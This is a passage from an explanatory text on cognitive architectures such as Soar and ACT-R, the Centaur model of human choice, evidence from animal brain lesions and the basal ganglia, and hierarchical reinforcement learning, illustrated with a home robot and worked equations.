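If no operator fits, or several fit and nothing favours one of them, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate, a workspace for solving that problem with the same cycle. A substate can reach an impasse of its own, so Soar builds a hierarchy of subgoals as it runs. Once it finds an answer, it stores a new rule that avoids the impasse next time, which is another case of amortized control.

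### Where value enters

Every ACT-R rule has a utility, a number that influences which rule runs when several match. After a reward, ACT-R updates all the rules that have run since the last one:

U(new) = U(old) + a[R − U(old)]

R is the reward credited to the rule, and a is the learning rate. Suppose the home robot's rule for taking the hallway has a utility of 5, a is 0.2 and the trip earns 10. The utility rises to 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. A second success raises it to 6.8, and a failure worth 0 then lowers it to 5.44. ACT-R also subtracts the seconds between the rule running and the reward arriving from the reward's value. If the rule ran three seconds before a reward of 10, R is 7 and the first update raises the utility to only 5.4.

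Soar starts with preferences, which need no numbers. A rule can reject an operator, rank it above another, or mark it as a last resort. In the home robot, one rule could reject moving forwards while a person is in the way, and another could rank recharging above fetching when the battery is below 20 percent. Where such rules don't settle the choice, Soar can use learned values. It updates them by temporal difference learning, which in its standard form moves each value towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next step:

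Q(new) = Q(old) + a[r + γ · Q(next) − Q(old)]

If "go to the charger" has a value of 4 and brings no immediate reward, but leads to "dock" with a value of 8, then with a = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 the value of "go to the charger" rises to 4 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 8 − 4) = 4.64.

Neither number is a drive, because a utility reflects how well a rule has worked in the past, while a drive reflects what the agent needs now. If "go to the charger" gained a high utility during a week of low batteries, it keeps that utility when the battery is full, unless the rule's conditions check the charge. Something must also compute the reward. Laird notes that programmers can conveniently write rules for this, but that a new task may then need new reward rules. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) similarly criticizes belief-desire-intention designs for not explaining where desires come from or how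 their strength changes.

An agent in either architecture also cannot read its own utilities. They affect its choices, but no rule can test them or change them directly. Laird suggests it may make sense to let agents read such numbers but not alter them. The home robot could then report that it now values recharging far more than fetching.

### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", later renamed the Common Model of Cognition, based on what ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture, Sigma, have in common. It consists of the five parts in the table and sixteen assumptions about how they work, such as the 50-millisecond cycle. It is too abstract to run as a program. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* that the model includes only what the community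 can agree is necessary for a humanlike mind. The absence of a motivation module therefore means that the community has not agreed on one, and is not evidence that minds do without one.

Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question the standard of evidence behind the claim that architectures are converging. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) objects to the comparison with the standard model of particle physics, because a model of the mind has no symmetry laws to make it predictive and researchers haven't agreed on a level of detail for describing its parts. The convergence is also less surprising than it looks because, as with the three-layer robots, related designs are likely to resemble one another. The Common Model draws on Allen Newell's work on unified theories of cognition, and Newell was one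 of Soar's creators.

Rosenbloom and colleagues propose two more modules. An emotion module would read the state of the body and produce a few numbers, such as how pleasant and how arousing the situation is. It would filter the messages between working memory and the other modules, and could change how those modules work. A metacognitive assessment module would monitor the system itself for signs such as surprise or familiarity. The emotion module might also supply rewards for procedural learning, which is the closest it comes to motivation. But the proposal does not specify how the module would rank a cup against a charger.

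Attendees at a 2022 workshop initially agreed on a simpler version, but two later rounds of emails about the refined version produced no consensus, even among those attendees. By contrast, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, argue that an agent can reason about its own thinking with the existing modules and a little more information in working memory.

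Brain scans have not yet shown where emotion should connect in a cognitive architecture. Researchers at MathPsych (2026) compared a version in which emotion enters only through perception with versions in which it reaches every module, adjusts the connections between modules, or does both. None of the alternatives fitted the scans significantly better than the perception-only version. The researchers inferred emotion from task events, so the signal may have been too crude to distinguish the versions.

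### Reaction times and brain regions

ACT-R predicts how long a task takes by adding up the time its modules need. In a 1974 experiment by John Anderson, who later led the development of ACT-R, people memorised sentences such as "the hippie is in the park". They took about 1.11 seconds to recognise a sentence if its person and place each appeared in only that sentence, and about 1.36 seconds if each appeared in three sentences.

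ACT-R explains the delay by dividing a limited amount of activation among all the facts connected to a person or place. The more facts there are, the less activation each receives, and retrieving a fact with activation A takes

retrieval time = F · e^(−A)

where F is a constant that the modeller fits to the data. If learning another fact about the hippie lowers A by 0.35, retrieval takes about 1.4 times as long, for example 0.42 seconds instead of 0.3. The time to read the sentence and press a key stays the same.

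Anderson's group also assigned each ACT-R module to a brain region and tested the assignments with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a slow, indirect sign of brain activity. If a model keeps its memory module busy for 0.4 seconds in an easy condition and 0.8 seconds in a hard one, the total response in the corresponding region should double. As *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) explains, once the modeller fixes the model and the regions, ACT-R predicts the relative timing and size of the responses without further adjustment. The modeller still fits the shape of the response separately for each region. This is a stricter test than fitting reaction times alone, because one model must match several regions at once.

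### The Common Model against six rival layouts

In the largest test of the Common Model, *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data* (2021), Stocco, Sibert and colleagues used Human Connectome Project brain scans from 200 healthy young adults performing tasks that covered seven areas of thought. They matched each of the model's five parts to a brain region. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease that uses the same mapping, assigns working memory to the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory to the basal ganglia, long-term memory to the hippocampus and nearby temporal lobe, and perception and action to the sensory and motor cortices.

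The team then compared seven ways of connecting these regions, using a method called dynamic causal modelling. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, give its basic equation:

dy/dt = A·y + C·x

Here y is the activity in each region, x is the events in the task, C determines how they drive the regions, and A contains the connection strengths. If the prefrontal cortex has an activity of 2 and its connection to the motor cortex has a strength of 0.3, it raises motor activity at a rate of 0.6. Setting a strength to zero removes that connection, so each layout is a different pattern of zeros.

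Three of the rival models were hierarchies in which activity runs from perception through the memories to action. They differed only in where the basal ganglia came in the chain. The other three were hub-and-spoke layouts, in which every other region connects only to a hub in the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe. The Common Model fitted far better than any of the six, in every area of thought and overall.

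This counts against a one-way chain like the old sense-plan-act pipeline. It is weak evidence about layered control in general, because the rival hierarchies sent no information back down, while most layered robots send it both ways. Sibert and colleagues point out that the Common Model is roughly a hub-and-spoke layout, with working memory as the hub and a direct connection between perception and action. Its advantage over the prefrontal hub therefore depends largely on that one direct connection. None of the seven layouts included a region for motivation, so the comparison could not show whether the brain has a separate one.

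All three researchers who first proposed the Common Model also co-authored the test. Their involvement does not make the result wrong, but the choice of rival models matters a great deal. Five regions can have 20 one-way connections between them, which allows 2^20 layouts, or about a million. Hake, Sibert and Stocco acknowledge in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data* that the comparison may have left out a better layout.

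A reanalysis of the same scans used Granger causality, a method that does not start from a fixed layout. It tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's activity beyond what that second region's own past provides. Of 25 possible connections, counting each region's effect on itself, 22 matched the Common Model. The analysis also suggested new connections from perception and action to long-term memory, which could help store what happened and what the person did. But the connections varied considerably from task to task, and adding more regions could change them.

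Sibert and colleagues tested the model again on 168 people from the project who lay in the scanner for two 14-minute sessions without a task. The Common Model again outperformed the same six alternative models. These later studies make it less likely that the first result came from a single method or set of tasks, but they use the same data source and the same five model components. Studies of brain damage can test the assigned functions more directly because they show what an animal loses when a region stops working.

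### Different designs can make the same predictions

A good fit to behaviour does not show that a mind has the parts in the model. Suppose someone has to check whether a digit was on a list of n digits. A serial mind compares them one at a time, taking c seconds for each. A parallel mind compares all of them at once but divides its effort equally, so each comparison runs at 1/n of full speed and they all finish after n · c seconds. If reading the digit and pressing a key take t seconds, both designs predict

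response time = t + n · c

Average response times cannot distinguish them, however many people take part. Philosophers and psychologists call this the identifiability problem.

Free parameters, the numbers a modeller may adjust to fit the data, add to this problem. In this example, t and c are both free, so the formula fits the average times for any two list lengths perfectly and can only be tested with a third. Architectures limit this kind of fitting to some extent, because constants such as the 50-millisecond cycle have to work across many tasks, but modellers can also change the architecture itself. Laird reports that Soar normally uses a new rule as soon as it has learned it, and that to match human learning closely, researchers had to modify Soar so that it used a rule only after learning it several times. ACT-R already worked this way. Two architectures can therefore come to behave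 alike because researchers adjusted one of them to fit the data.

### Centaur, a model without modules

Centaur, a recent language model, predicts people well without any of these divisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and described each experiment in plain text. They then trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict what each person would choose next. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal in number to 0.15 percent of the original model's, and took about five days on one processor.

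The test used people whose data had been kept out of Centaur's training. Each model's score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to a person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, specialised cognitive models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 57 and 56 percent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also predicted response times better, accounting for 87 percent of their variation, compared with 77 percent for the cognitive models.

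Centaur also coped with some changes. In a gambling task with three options, a kind of task missing from its training data, it scored 0.42 against 0.98 for a specialised model, where lower is better. Guessing among three equally likely options would score 1.10, so the specialised model did little better than guessing and was easy to beat. The named rivals were theories of particular kinds of decision, such as prospect theory for risky choices, so Centaur's results do not show that it would beat a full ACT-R model of the same task.

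The critics mostly object to treating prediction as explanation. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes the collection of experiments but disputes Binz and colleagues' claims about what the model contributes to theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no mechanisms of thought and the same method could model data unrelated to people. Binz and colleagues found, however, that Centaur predicted human choices in economic games with 64 percent accuracy, compared with 35 percent for an artificial agent's choices. That result shows what Centaur learned from this training data, but doesn't show what the method would learn from other data.

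The dispute is clearest in the two-step task. A player looks for treasure by choosing one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other. Suppose a ship makes an unusual trip and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats rewarded choices will pick the same ship again, much as ACT-R's utility update would. A player who uses a model of the routes will pick the other ship, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. When Centaur played by itself, it reproduced the range of human strategies from one of these extremes to the other. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) replies that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice with a model of the routes.

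The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that other critics, Bowers and his colleagues, found large differences between Centaur and people in short-term memory and reaction time. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and that users could prompt it to respond in a millisecond. Bowers concludes that nobody should trust it to generalise beyond its training data. That is too sweeping, because Centaur succeeded in tests on new tasks, but the memory result shows that a model can predict people's choices accurately without having human limits.

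Centaur also weakens a common argument for cognitive architectures. If a network with no separate memory, value or motor modules can predict people's behavior this well, ACT-R's good fits are not enough to show that people have those modules. That would take other evidence, such as brain data or behavior that a model without them would fail to predict.

### A good model of a person and a good machine

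Human limits can be a disadvantage in a machine. ACT-R's small working memory helps it model people, but it also means that ACT-R must repeatedly store and retrieve intermediate results. Laird notes that real-world applications often add special buffers to avoid this. Soar doesn't have the limit, which makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to reproduce human short-term memory. Centaur's ability to recall 256 digits makes it a less accurate model of a person, but would be useful in the home robot.

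Kotseruba and Tsotsos gathered information on more than 900 practical projects, which shows that people can build useful systems with cognitive architectures. It does not show that the division into modules made those systems useful, because that would require comparing systems with and without the division on the same task. An agent's abilities may also come from the program built on the architecture. Soar, for example, has no real perceptual system for physical sensors, so the agent Rosie, which runs on Soar, has its own. Kotseruba and Tsotsos often could not tell from publications whether an ability came from the architecture or the program.

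Cognitive architectures may also draw the boundary between thought and movement in the wrong place. Another talk at MathPsych described ACT-R models of pianists improvising chords above a written bass line. Experienced pianists learn this faster than novices, which suggests that habitual hand movements help them find the chords. The researchers used expected finger positions as cues for recalling chords, but the cues were often too weak to outweigh differences in how common the chords were. They argue that ACT-R needs new connections between movement and memory, because most architectures treat movement only as the result of a decision.

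Designers of language-model agents have begun to borrow the same divisions. *COGENT* (2026), which simulates people using software, cites ACT-R as a reason to separate noticing, remembering, interpreting, choosing and acting. It is meant to behave like a human user, so human limits are part of the goal. For a machine that only has to do its job well, Laird leaves open whether Soar could still plan and solve complex problems with a working memory as small as ACT-R's.

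## Evidence from animal brains

Since the nineteenth century, physiologists have removed or silenced parts of animals' nervous systems to observe what the rest can do alone. Scans of healthy people, like those used to test the Common Model, cannot show this. The five parts of the vertebrate nervous system that matter most here are listed roughly from bottom to top.

| Part | Main work in controlling behaviour | Rough equivalent in the home robot |
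|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | Limb rhythms and reflexes | The wheel controller |
| Brainstem | Starting and regulating whole-body movements | Routines for driving, turning and backing away |
| Hypothalamus | Tracking bodily needs | The battery monitor |
| Basal ganglia | Choosing between competing actions | The part that picks the cup or the charger |
| Cortex | Flexible, skilled movement guided by detailed perception | Object recognition and planning |

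### Removing the upper parts

A spinal cord cut off from the brain can still coordinate several joints and respond to signals from the body. Circuits in the cord called central pattern generators produce the rhythm of stepping, though the cord has no information about where to walk. These circuits can also produce "fictive" locomotion, in which the motor nerves fire in a walking rhythm although the legs do not move. Merel and colleagues note that this is hard to test directly in people, though the basic movements of walking seem to be partly innate.

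Decerebration removes the whole cerebrum, including the cortex and basal ganglia. Depending on where the surgeon cuts, a cat may still walk spontaneously, or it may walk only when an experimenter stimulates a part of the brainstem called the mesencephalic locomotor region. In an intact cat, the hypothalamus and basal ganglia send signals to this region. The cat that needs stimulation can still coordinate its steps, so a control layer can produce a movement by itself yet depend on an outside signal to start it.

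Besides walking, decerebrate rats can groom spontaneously and coordinate their feeding, and their fear, escape and defence responses are intact (Humphries, Gurney and Prescott, 2005, *Is there an integrative center in the vertebrate brain-stem*). Newborn rats, whose basal ganglia are not yet connected, have a complete set of feeding movements by their third day. The brainstem must therefore have some way of choosing between actions.

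Cats and dogs often behave almost normally once they recover from decortication, which removes only the cortex. Merel and colleagues quote a 1938 description by David Rioch of cats that walked into a corner in the first days after surgery and kept pushing, butting their heads against the wall. Later they turned aside after bumping into an obstacle or touching it with their whiskers. Male rodents without a cortex can mate and father pups. But Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space*, notes that such animals lack skilled movement, do badly at various learning tasks, and depend more on whatever stimulus is in front of them.

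The recovery period makes these results harder to interpret. Rioch's cats may have recovered from the shock of surgery, or the remaining parts of their brains may have adapted to working without the rest, since animals can still learn some things without a cortex. The experiments show what the lower layers can do after this period, which may be more than they do in an intact animal.

Damaging or silencing part of the cortex shows more precisely what the cortex adds. In one experiment, rats with damage to the motor cortex on both sides crossed a simple obstacle course as well as healthy rats when the obstacles stayed still, but could not adapt quickly enough when the obstacles occasionally moved. In another, researchers silenced part of the motor cortex by cooling it, and the rats became worse at grasping food pellets until it warmed up. The lower layers can apparently handle familiar movements,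 but not surprises or fine paw movements.

The motor cortex may also train the layers below it. Rats that had learned a complex movement could still perform it after researchers removed their motor cortex, but rats that lost their motor cortex before training could not learn it. Merel and colleagues see this as a form of amortized control. They also cite evidence for the reverse, in which lower regions generate exploration and the cortex stores some of the learned patterns.

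Damage to the cortex impairs movement far more in primates than in other animals. In the late nineteenth century, Friedrich Goltz removed the cortex from animals other than primates and saw little change, while David Ferrier removed only the motor cortex from a monkey and partly paralysed it. A stroke that damages the motor cortex also partly paralyses people at first, and they usually recover a good deal but not their fine motor skills. Monkeys and humans have more direct connections from the cortex to the spinal cord than other animals do, which help with precise finger movements.

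How well a lower layer can work without the upper layer depends on how much control the upper layer has taken over. If a home robot's planner only names destinations, the robot can still roll and stop safely when the planner fails. But if a camera-based layer directly steers each finger of the robot's gripper, the gripper stops working when that layer fails.

### Where drives come from

A flatworm can still feed without its brain, but it loses control of its motivation to feed. Prescott describes experiments by Koopowitz and co-workers on the marine flatworm *Notoplana*. When food touches the rear edge of an intact worm, the worm grips it, turns its front end round to take it, and passes it to its mouth. After a few large items, it stops eating. A worm without a brain moves the food straight along its underside to its mouth, and keeps doing so even when its gut is completely full. When the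 researchers cut the main rear nerves on one side, that side fed like a brainless worm and the other side fed normally.

Rats and cats without a cortex still eat and drink when their bodies need it. Their hypothalamus, which is below the cortex, receives information about blood sugar, hydration, hormones and the gut. Stimulating particular sites there makes an animal want to do particular things, and researchers have linked some cell clusters in the hypothalamus to aggression and others to sexual behaviour.

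The hypothalamus influences movement through a direct route to brainstem centres that trigger patterns of movement, and through indirect routes via the basal ganglia or the frontal cortex. Merel and colleagues suggest that the direct route coarsely selects a behaviour, while the frontal route refines the animal's goals over a longer period. A direct route in the home robot would turn it towards the charger when its battery ran low, and an indirect route would calculate whether it could deliver the cup first. The simulated Mars rover that needed its planner to forecast fuel had only an indirect route.

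This is good evidence that a brain can keep its drives working without its most sophisticated layer, but weaker evidence for a self-contained motivation module. Wilson and Prescott point out that mammals maintain their body temperature through separate loops for shivering, burning fat and narrowing the blood vessels in the skin, each with its own sensors and no shared measure of body temperature. Researchers have looked for brain mechanisms that hold such quantities at a fixed target but found little evidence of them, and Wilson and Prescott prefer to speak of balance points that emerge from many processes. A drive formula like CLARION's, which starts from one measured deficit, may therefore be simpler than the biology.

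### The basal ganglia as a selector

An animal's behaviours compete for the same muscles. If each of n behaviours inhibits every other one directly, they need n(n − 1) connections. If each has one connection to a central switch and one back, they need only 2n. For fifty behaviours, the switch reduces the number of connections from 2,450 to 100. Prescott argues that this saving matters more as brains grow, because large brains cannot keep their parts as densely connected as small ones can.

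The basal ganglia are his main candidate for the switch. Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, explain how they work:

1. Output cells fire constantly, even at rest, and inhibit the movement centres in the midbrain and brainstem.
2. Input cells, in a region called the striatum, are almost silent at rest and hard to activate. They receive proposals for movement from the cortex, along with signals from the thalamus, a relay station for information from the senses and other parts of the brain.
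3. When enough signals reach the input cells for one movement, those cells inhibit the matching output cells.
4. The output cells go quiet, and the movement centre they were holding back is free to act.

Using light to activate the input cells that control the tongue makes an animal lick, even without a command from the motor cortex.

The circuit also needs a way to compare proposals. In the models built by Prescott, Gurney, Redgrave and others, each proposal weakens the brake on its own action and strengthens the brake on all actions. Leaving out most of the circuitry, the brake on action i is

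brake(i) = b + w · Σ s(k) − s(i)

where s(i) is the strength of the proposal for that action, the sum covers all proposals, b is the resting level of the brake and w is the strength of the shared effect. The action is released when its brake falls to zero or below. Suppose b is 0.2 and w is 0.4, and an animal has proposals to flee (0.8), eat (0.5) and groom (0.2). The brakes are 0 for fleeing, 0.3 for eating and 0.6 for grooming, so the animal flees. If the danger and the urge to groom both disappear, the brake on eating becomes 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the animal eats, although its proposal to eat is no stronger than before. A proposal of 0.2 would fail even with no competition.

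The basal ganglia can release several actions at once if different modules control them, although they are usually described as releasing one at a time. Frost-Nylén and colleagues describe separate modules for the forelimbs, hindlimbs, trunk, face and eyes. Each input cell inhibits only neighbours within about 0.15 millimetres, so actions compete within a module but not between modules. This is why people can walk and chew gum at the same time but cannot turn left and right at once.

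Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006) tested the idea in *A robot model of the basal ganglia* by putting a simulation of the circuit in control of a small mobile robot. Their earlier simulations had used hand-made input signals, so they could not show whether the circuit would cope with noisy sensors or produce sensible sequences of behaviour. In a foraging task based on observations of animals, the robot selected actions effectively across a wide range of sensory and motivational conditions. When several proposals were very strong at once, its behaviour broke down in ways that resembled the behaviour of animals in conflict. The team also reports that a version of the model did better than a standard winner-takes-all rule in a separate survival task.

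The breakdowns are more informative than the successes, because many mechanisms can choose well but fewer fail as animals do. Still, the robot shows only that such a circuit could choose actions. The simulation did not include learning, and it fixed the level of dopamine, a chemical that makes the real circuit release actions more readily. Prescott and Wilson (2023), in *Understanding brain functional architecture through robotics*, note that robots of this kind typically also need parts not modelled on brains to connect the simulated circuit to the sensors and motors.

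The basal ganglia cannot be the only selector either, since decerebrate rats choose between actions without them. Humphries and colleagues tested an old proposal that the reticular formation, the core of the brainstem, makes these choices. They examined a model from the 1960s, later revised, in which a dozen modules each receive part of the sensory information and exchange estimates until most of them agree on one behaviour. The model's originator had claimed that the revised version always reached agreement within 30 steps, but it failed to in 1,501 of 10,000 simulated runs. Some versions still controlled a robot well in a survival task, depending on how the sensors were connected to the modules.

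### How well subsumption fits

Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered control architectures in robots and vertebrates*, compared brains with Brooks's subsumption architecture and described parallels in how rats defend themselves. Higher parts of the rat's brain respond to more complex kinds of threat, and they can suppress or adjust the responses of lower parts. Lesion studies also support the comparison, since lower layers keep working to some extent without the higher ones.

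The comparison fails when different kinds of behaviour compete. A fixed order of priority may be enough within defence, but whether an adult animal puts feeding, mating or defence first changes with its circumstances. Subsumption had the same problem with the cup and the charger. Prescott and colleagues therefore argue that vertebrates also have a specialised selector, the basal ganglia, and suggest that layered robots might use one too.

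Fish also have a low-level override of the kind that Hartley and Pipitone found missing in subsumption. Two giant brainstem cells, called Mauthner cells, take part in the sudden turn a fish makes to escape a predator. Removing them does not prevent the escape and only mildly affects its speed or strength. Their main function may be to suppress all competing behaviours before any can interfere with the escape.

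Jellyfish may match subsumption more closely than vertebrates do. *Aurelia aurita* has no brain, but it has one nerve net for swimming and another for feeding, with few connections between them. Activity in the feeding net can slow or stop the swimming rhythm, or sometimes speed it up.

The cortex, the brain's upper layer, grew much larger in mammals, but evolution did not add it to a finished lower brain. Brooks's view that evolution adds new parts on top of old ones is therefore also only partly right. Lampreys, whose ancestors separated from those of mammals about 500 million years ago, have a forerunner of the cortex, with a motor area connected to the midbrain, brainstem and spinal cord. Their basal ganglia are also almost the same as those of mammals.

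### Layers that shape each other

Wilson and Prescott also treat two-way constraint between layers as a reason not to describe the brain as a chain of command. Their main example is vision. A newborn's eye movements depend mostly on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that selects targets to look at. It seems to have a crude template for faces, perhaps as simple as three high-contrast blobs positioned like two eyes and a mouth. By turning the baby's eyes towards faces, it determines what visual input the cortex receives and therefore what the cortex learns. At about two months, the cortical system begins to distinguish one face from another. Over the first months it also gains more control of eye movements, largely by changing which targets the colliculus selects.

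The lower layer trains the upper one, which later directs it. After damage to the visual cortex, the older subcortical system can still guide some behaviour without conscious awareness, a condition called blindsight.

"Top" and "bottom" can also mislead. The hypothalamus is below the cortex, yet some researchers place it at the top of the motor hierarchy because it influences what the animal is trying to achieve. The colliculus directs eye movements within milliseconds, but its basic design changes only over evolutionary time, so its timescale depends on which process one measures. The lesion studies still justify speaking of layers, because losing an upper part usually does less damage than losing a lower one, but they don't show that the part whose loss does the most damage controls the others.

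### A simulated fruit fly larva

Whole-animal models test whether layers work together as well as separately. Prescott and Wilson describe Salamandra Robotica, a robot that swims and walks using a model of the rhythm circuits in a vertebrate spinal cord. Sakagiannis, Jürgensen and Nawrot (2026), in *A behavioral architecture for realistic simulations of Drosophila larva locomotion and foraging*, go further up the nervous system. Their simulated larva has three layers based on subsumption:

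- The motor layer crawls, turns and feeds.
- The reactive layer adjusts these movements in response to smells and other cues.
- The adaptive layer learns which smells to approach or avoid.

Higher layers can adjust the movements below them with only a few signals. This fits the behavior of real larvae, which keep exploring after researchers destroy their brains.

The team first measured real larvae, which crawl at about 1.4 strides a second and bend from side to side at about 0.4 cycles a second. Each stride suppresses most of the bending. The team then built both rhythms into the motor layer and compared 200 simulated larvae with real ones exploring a dish. The two groups spread out at similar rates and showed similar individual variation in distance travelled and time spent crawling. Some of this agreement is built in, because the model draws the lengths of its runs and pauses from distributions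 fitted to real larvae.

A harder test came from adding the upper layers without changing the motor settings. The simulated larvae then climbed towards the source of an attractive smell, though the team presents this only as a qualitative match. For learned smells, it used a standard score:

preference = (larvae on the rewarded side − larvae on the other side) / all larvae

If 20 of 30 larvae end up on the rewarded side, the score is 0.33. In the simulation, as in real experiments, the score rose with repeated training and then levelled off. The same motor layer therefore supported new behaviours that had not been used to fit it. Sakagiannis and colleagues did not compare the layered larva with a flat controller, so the result does not show that the layers were necessary.

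None of these simulated experiments included hunger. In real larvae, hunger changes how the nervous system processes smells at several stages, including the areas for innate and learned responses. To add hunger to the model, a designer would have to connect it to more than one layer.

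## Hierarchical reinforcement learning

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper layer chooses what to do over the next several steps, and a lower layer chooses the individual actions. The layers learn by trial and error, whereas the simulated larva's motor layer was fitted to measurements of real larvae.

In theory, if an agent can observe everything that matters, a flat controller that chooses a new action at every step can do as well as any hierarchy. The main reason to add a layer is to learn or plan faster. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, expect gains in exploration, in transferring skills to new tasks, and in credit assignment (working out which earlier decisions led to a reward). They add that it is still unclear what makes a good hierarchy or which problems benefit from one.

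### Options

The standard building block is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined by three parts:

- a start set, the states in which the agent may begin the option
- a policy, which chooses actions while the option runs
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

In an option for docking with a battery charger, the start set could be every position from which the robot can see the charger. The policy steers the robot to the charger, and the stopping rule ends the option once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can use the same method to choose among single actions and longer options.

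The agent needs a value for each option in each state. Suppose option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in state s′. The return is

r₁ + γ · r₂ + … + γ^(k−1) · r_k + γ^k · (return from s′)

The agent has already collected the first k rewards. If it picks the best available option from s′ onwards, its expected return from there is the largest Q(s′, o′). Putting that estimate in place of the unknown return, and moving the old value a fraction a of the way towards the result, gives the update:

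Q(new) = Q(old) + a[r₁ + … + γ^(k−1) · r_k + γ^k · max Q(s′, o′) − Q(old)]

Suppose the home robot's option for crossing the hallway takes four steps, each with a reward of −1 for the energy used, and the best option in the kitchen has a value of 20. With γ = 0.9, the four rewards add up to −3.44 and the kitchen contributes 0.9⁴ × 20 = 13.12, for a total of 9.68. If the old value was 5 and a is 0.2, the new value is 5.94. This one update carries the kitchen's value back across the whole hallway, whereas an update for a single action carries it back by only one step.

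Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulated grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They supplied eight options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's exits. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with single actions spread accurate values outwards by one cell per round, while planning with the options gave every cell an accurate value after two rounds. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed single actions as well, because the options led only to hallways.

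At each step before an option ends, an agent can compare the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switch if choosing again has the higher value. When a person steps into the hallway, the home robot can abandon the crossing and wait, provided its value estimates take the person into account.

### How much search options save

An agent with 4 possible actions at each step has 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible 12-step plans. If it instead chooses among four options that each last 4 steps, it makes only three choices over the same 12 steps and has 4³ = 64 possible plans.

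Options shrink the search by excluding almost every route. If the only successful route turns after two steps and none of the options does, all 64 plans fail. A designer might keep the four single actions alongside the four options so that the successful route stays available, but there are then 19,198,016 ways to fill the 12 steps, more than without options. With the single actions included, the options help only if they lead the agent to a good plan early in its search.

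Sutton and colleagues also warn that adding options indiscriminately can make planning slower. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot doesn't have to learn the movements, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A controller that chose single movements could have found that combination.

### Managers that reward workers

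In feudal learning, the upper layer trains the lower one by setting subgoals and rewarding it for reaching them. Dayan and Hinton called the upper layer a manager in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, and the lower layer is often called the worker.

The design follows two rules, reward hiding and information hiding. Under reward hiding, the worker receives a reward whenever it reaches its subgoal, even if the subgoal was a bad choice. It receives nothing if it misses the subgoal but happens to achieve the manager's goal. The home robot's worker could therefore become good at reaching the kitchen door before the robot has ever delivered a cup. Under information hiding, the manager receives only the detail it needs for its own choices, and the worker receives its subgoal but not the larger goal behind it.

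Dayan and Hinton tested feudal reinforcement learning in a maze of 32 by 32 cells, which they divided into quarters, then quarters of quarters, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search for the goal within the current one. The feudal learner was slower than a flat learner at first, because many early movements did not carry out the orders and managers learned only from orders that the lower levels had obeyed. It then overtook the flat learner, because it could send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze without exploring everything on the way. The same pattern appeared after they moved the goal. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune the learners, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

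The method requires each worker to learn to carry out every order its manager might give, including useless ones, and its fixed division into quarters caused some detours. A manager with a coarse view may also lack a detail its decision depends on, which can make a task impossible to solve.

### MAXQ and option-critic

MAXQ and option-critic differ from feudal learning in where the subtasks come from. In MAXQ, an algorithm from the 1990s, the designer defines them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) explains that MAXQ then uses this hierarchy to split up the value function. The value of choosing a subtask within a larger task is

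Q(task, s, subtask) = V(subtask, s) + C(task, s, subtask)

where V is the return expected while the subtask runs and C is the return expected afterwards, until the larger task is finished. In the hallway example, V is −3.44, C is 13.12 and the sum is again 9.68. When the owner invents a new errand that crosses the same hallway, the robot can reuse V and has to learn only a new C.

Option-critic needs no subtasks from the designer, only the number of options. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, train the options' policies, their stopping rules and the choice between them on the reward for the whole task. The stopping rule learns from a difference:

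advantage = value of continuing the option − expected value of choosing again

If continuing an option is worth 6 and choosing again is worth 5, the advantage of continuing is 1, and training makes the option less likely to stop in that state. A negative advantage makes it more likely to stop. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal in a four-room grid after 1,000 episodes, option-critic recovered faster than two flat learners. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as useful.

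The weakness of this approach is that the task reward gives the agent no lasting reason to keep its options. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that single actions are enough to solve such tasks optimally, so learned options tend to disappear in the long run. In practice, either the options end after every step or one option takes over the whole task. One remedy is a deliberation cost, a margin by which a new option must beat the current one to replace it. The designer chooses this margin and so still partly controls how long options last.

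### Training both levels at once

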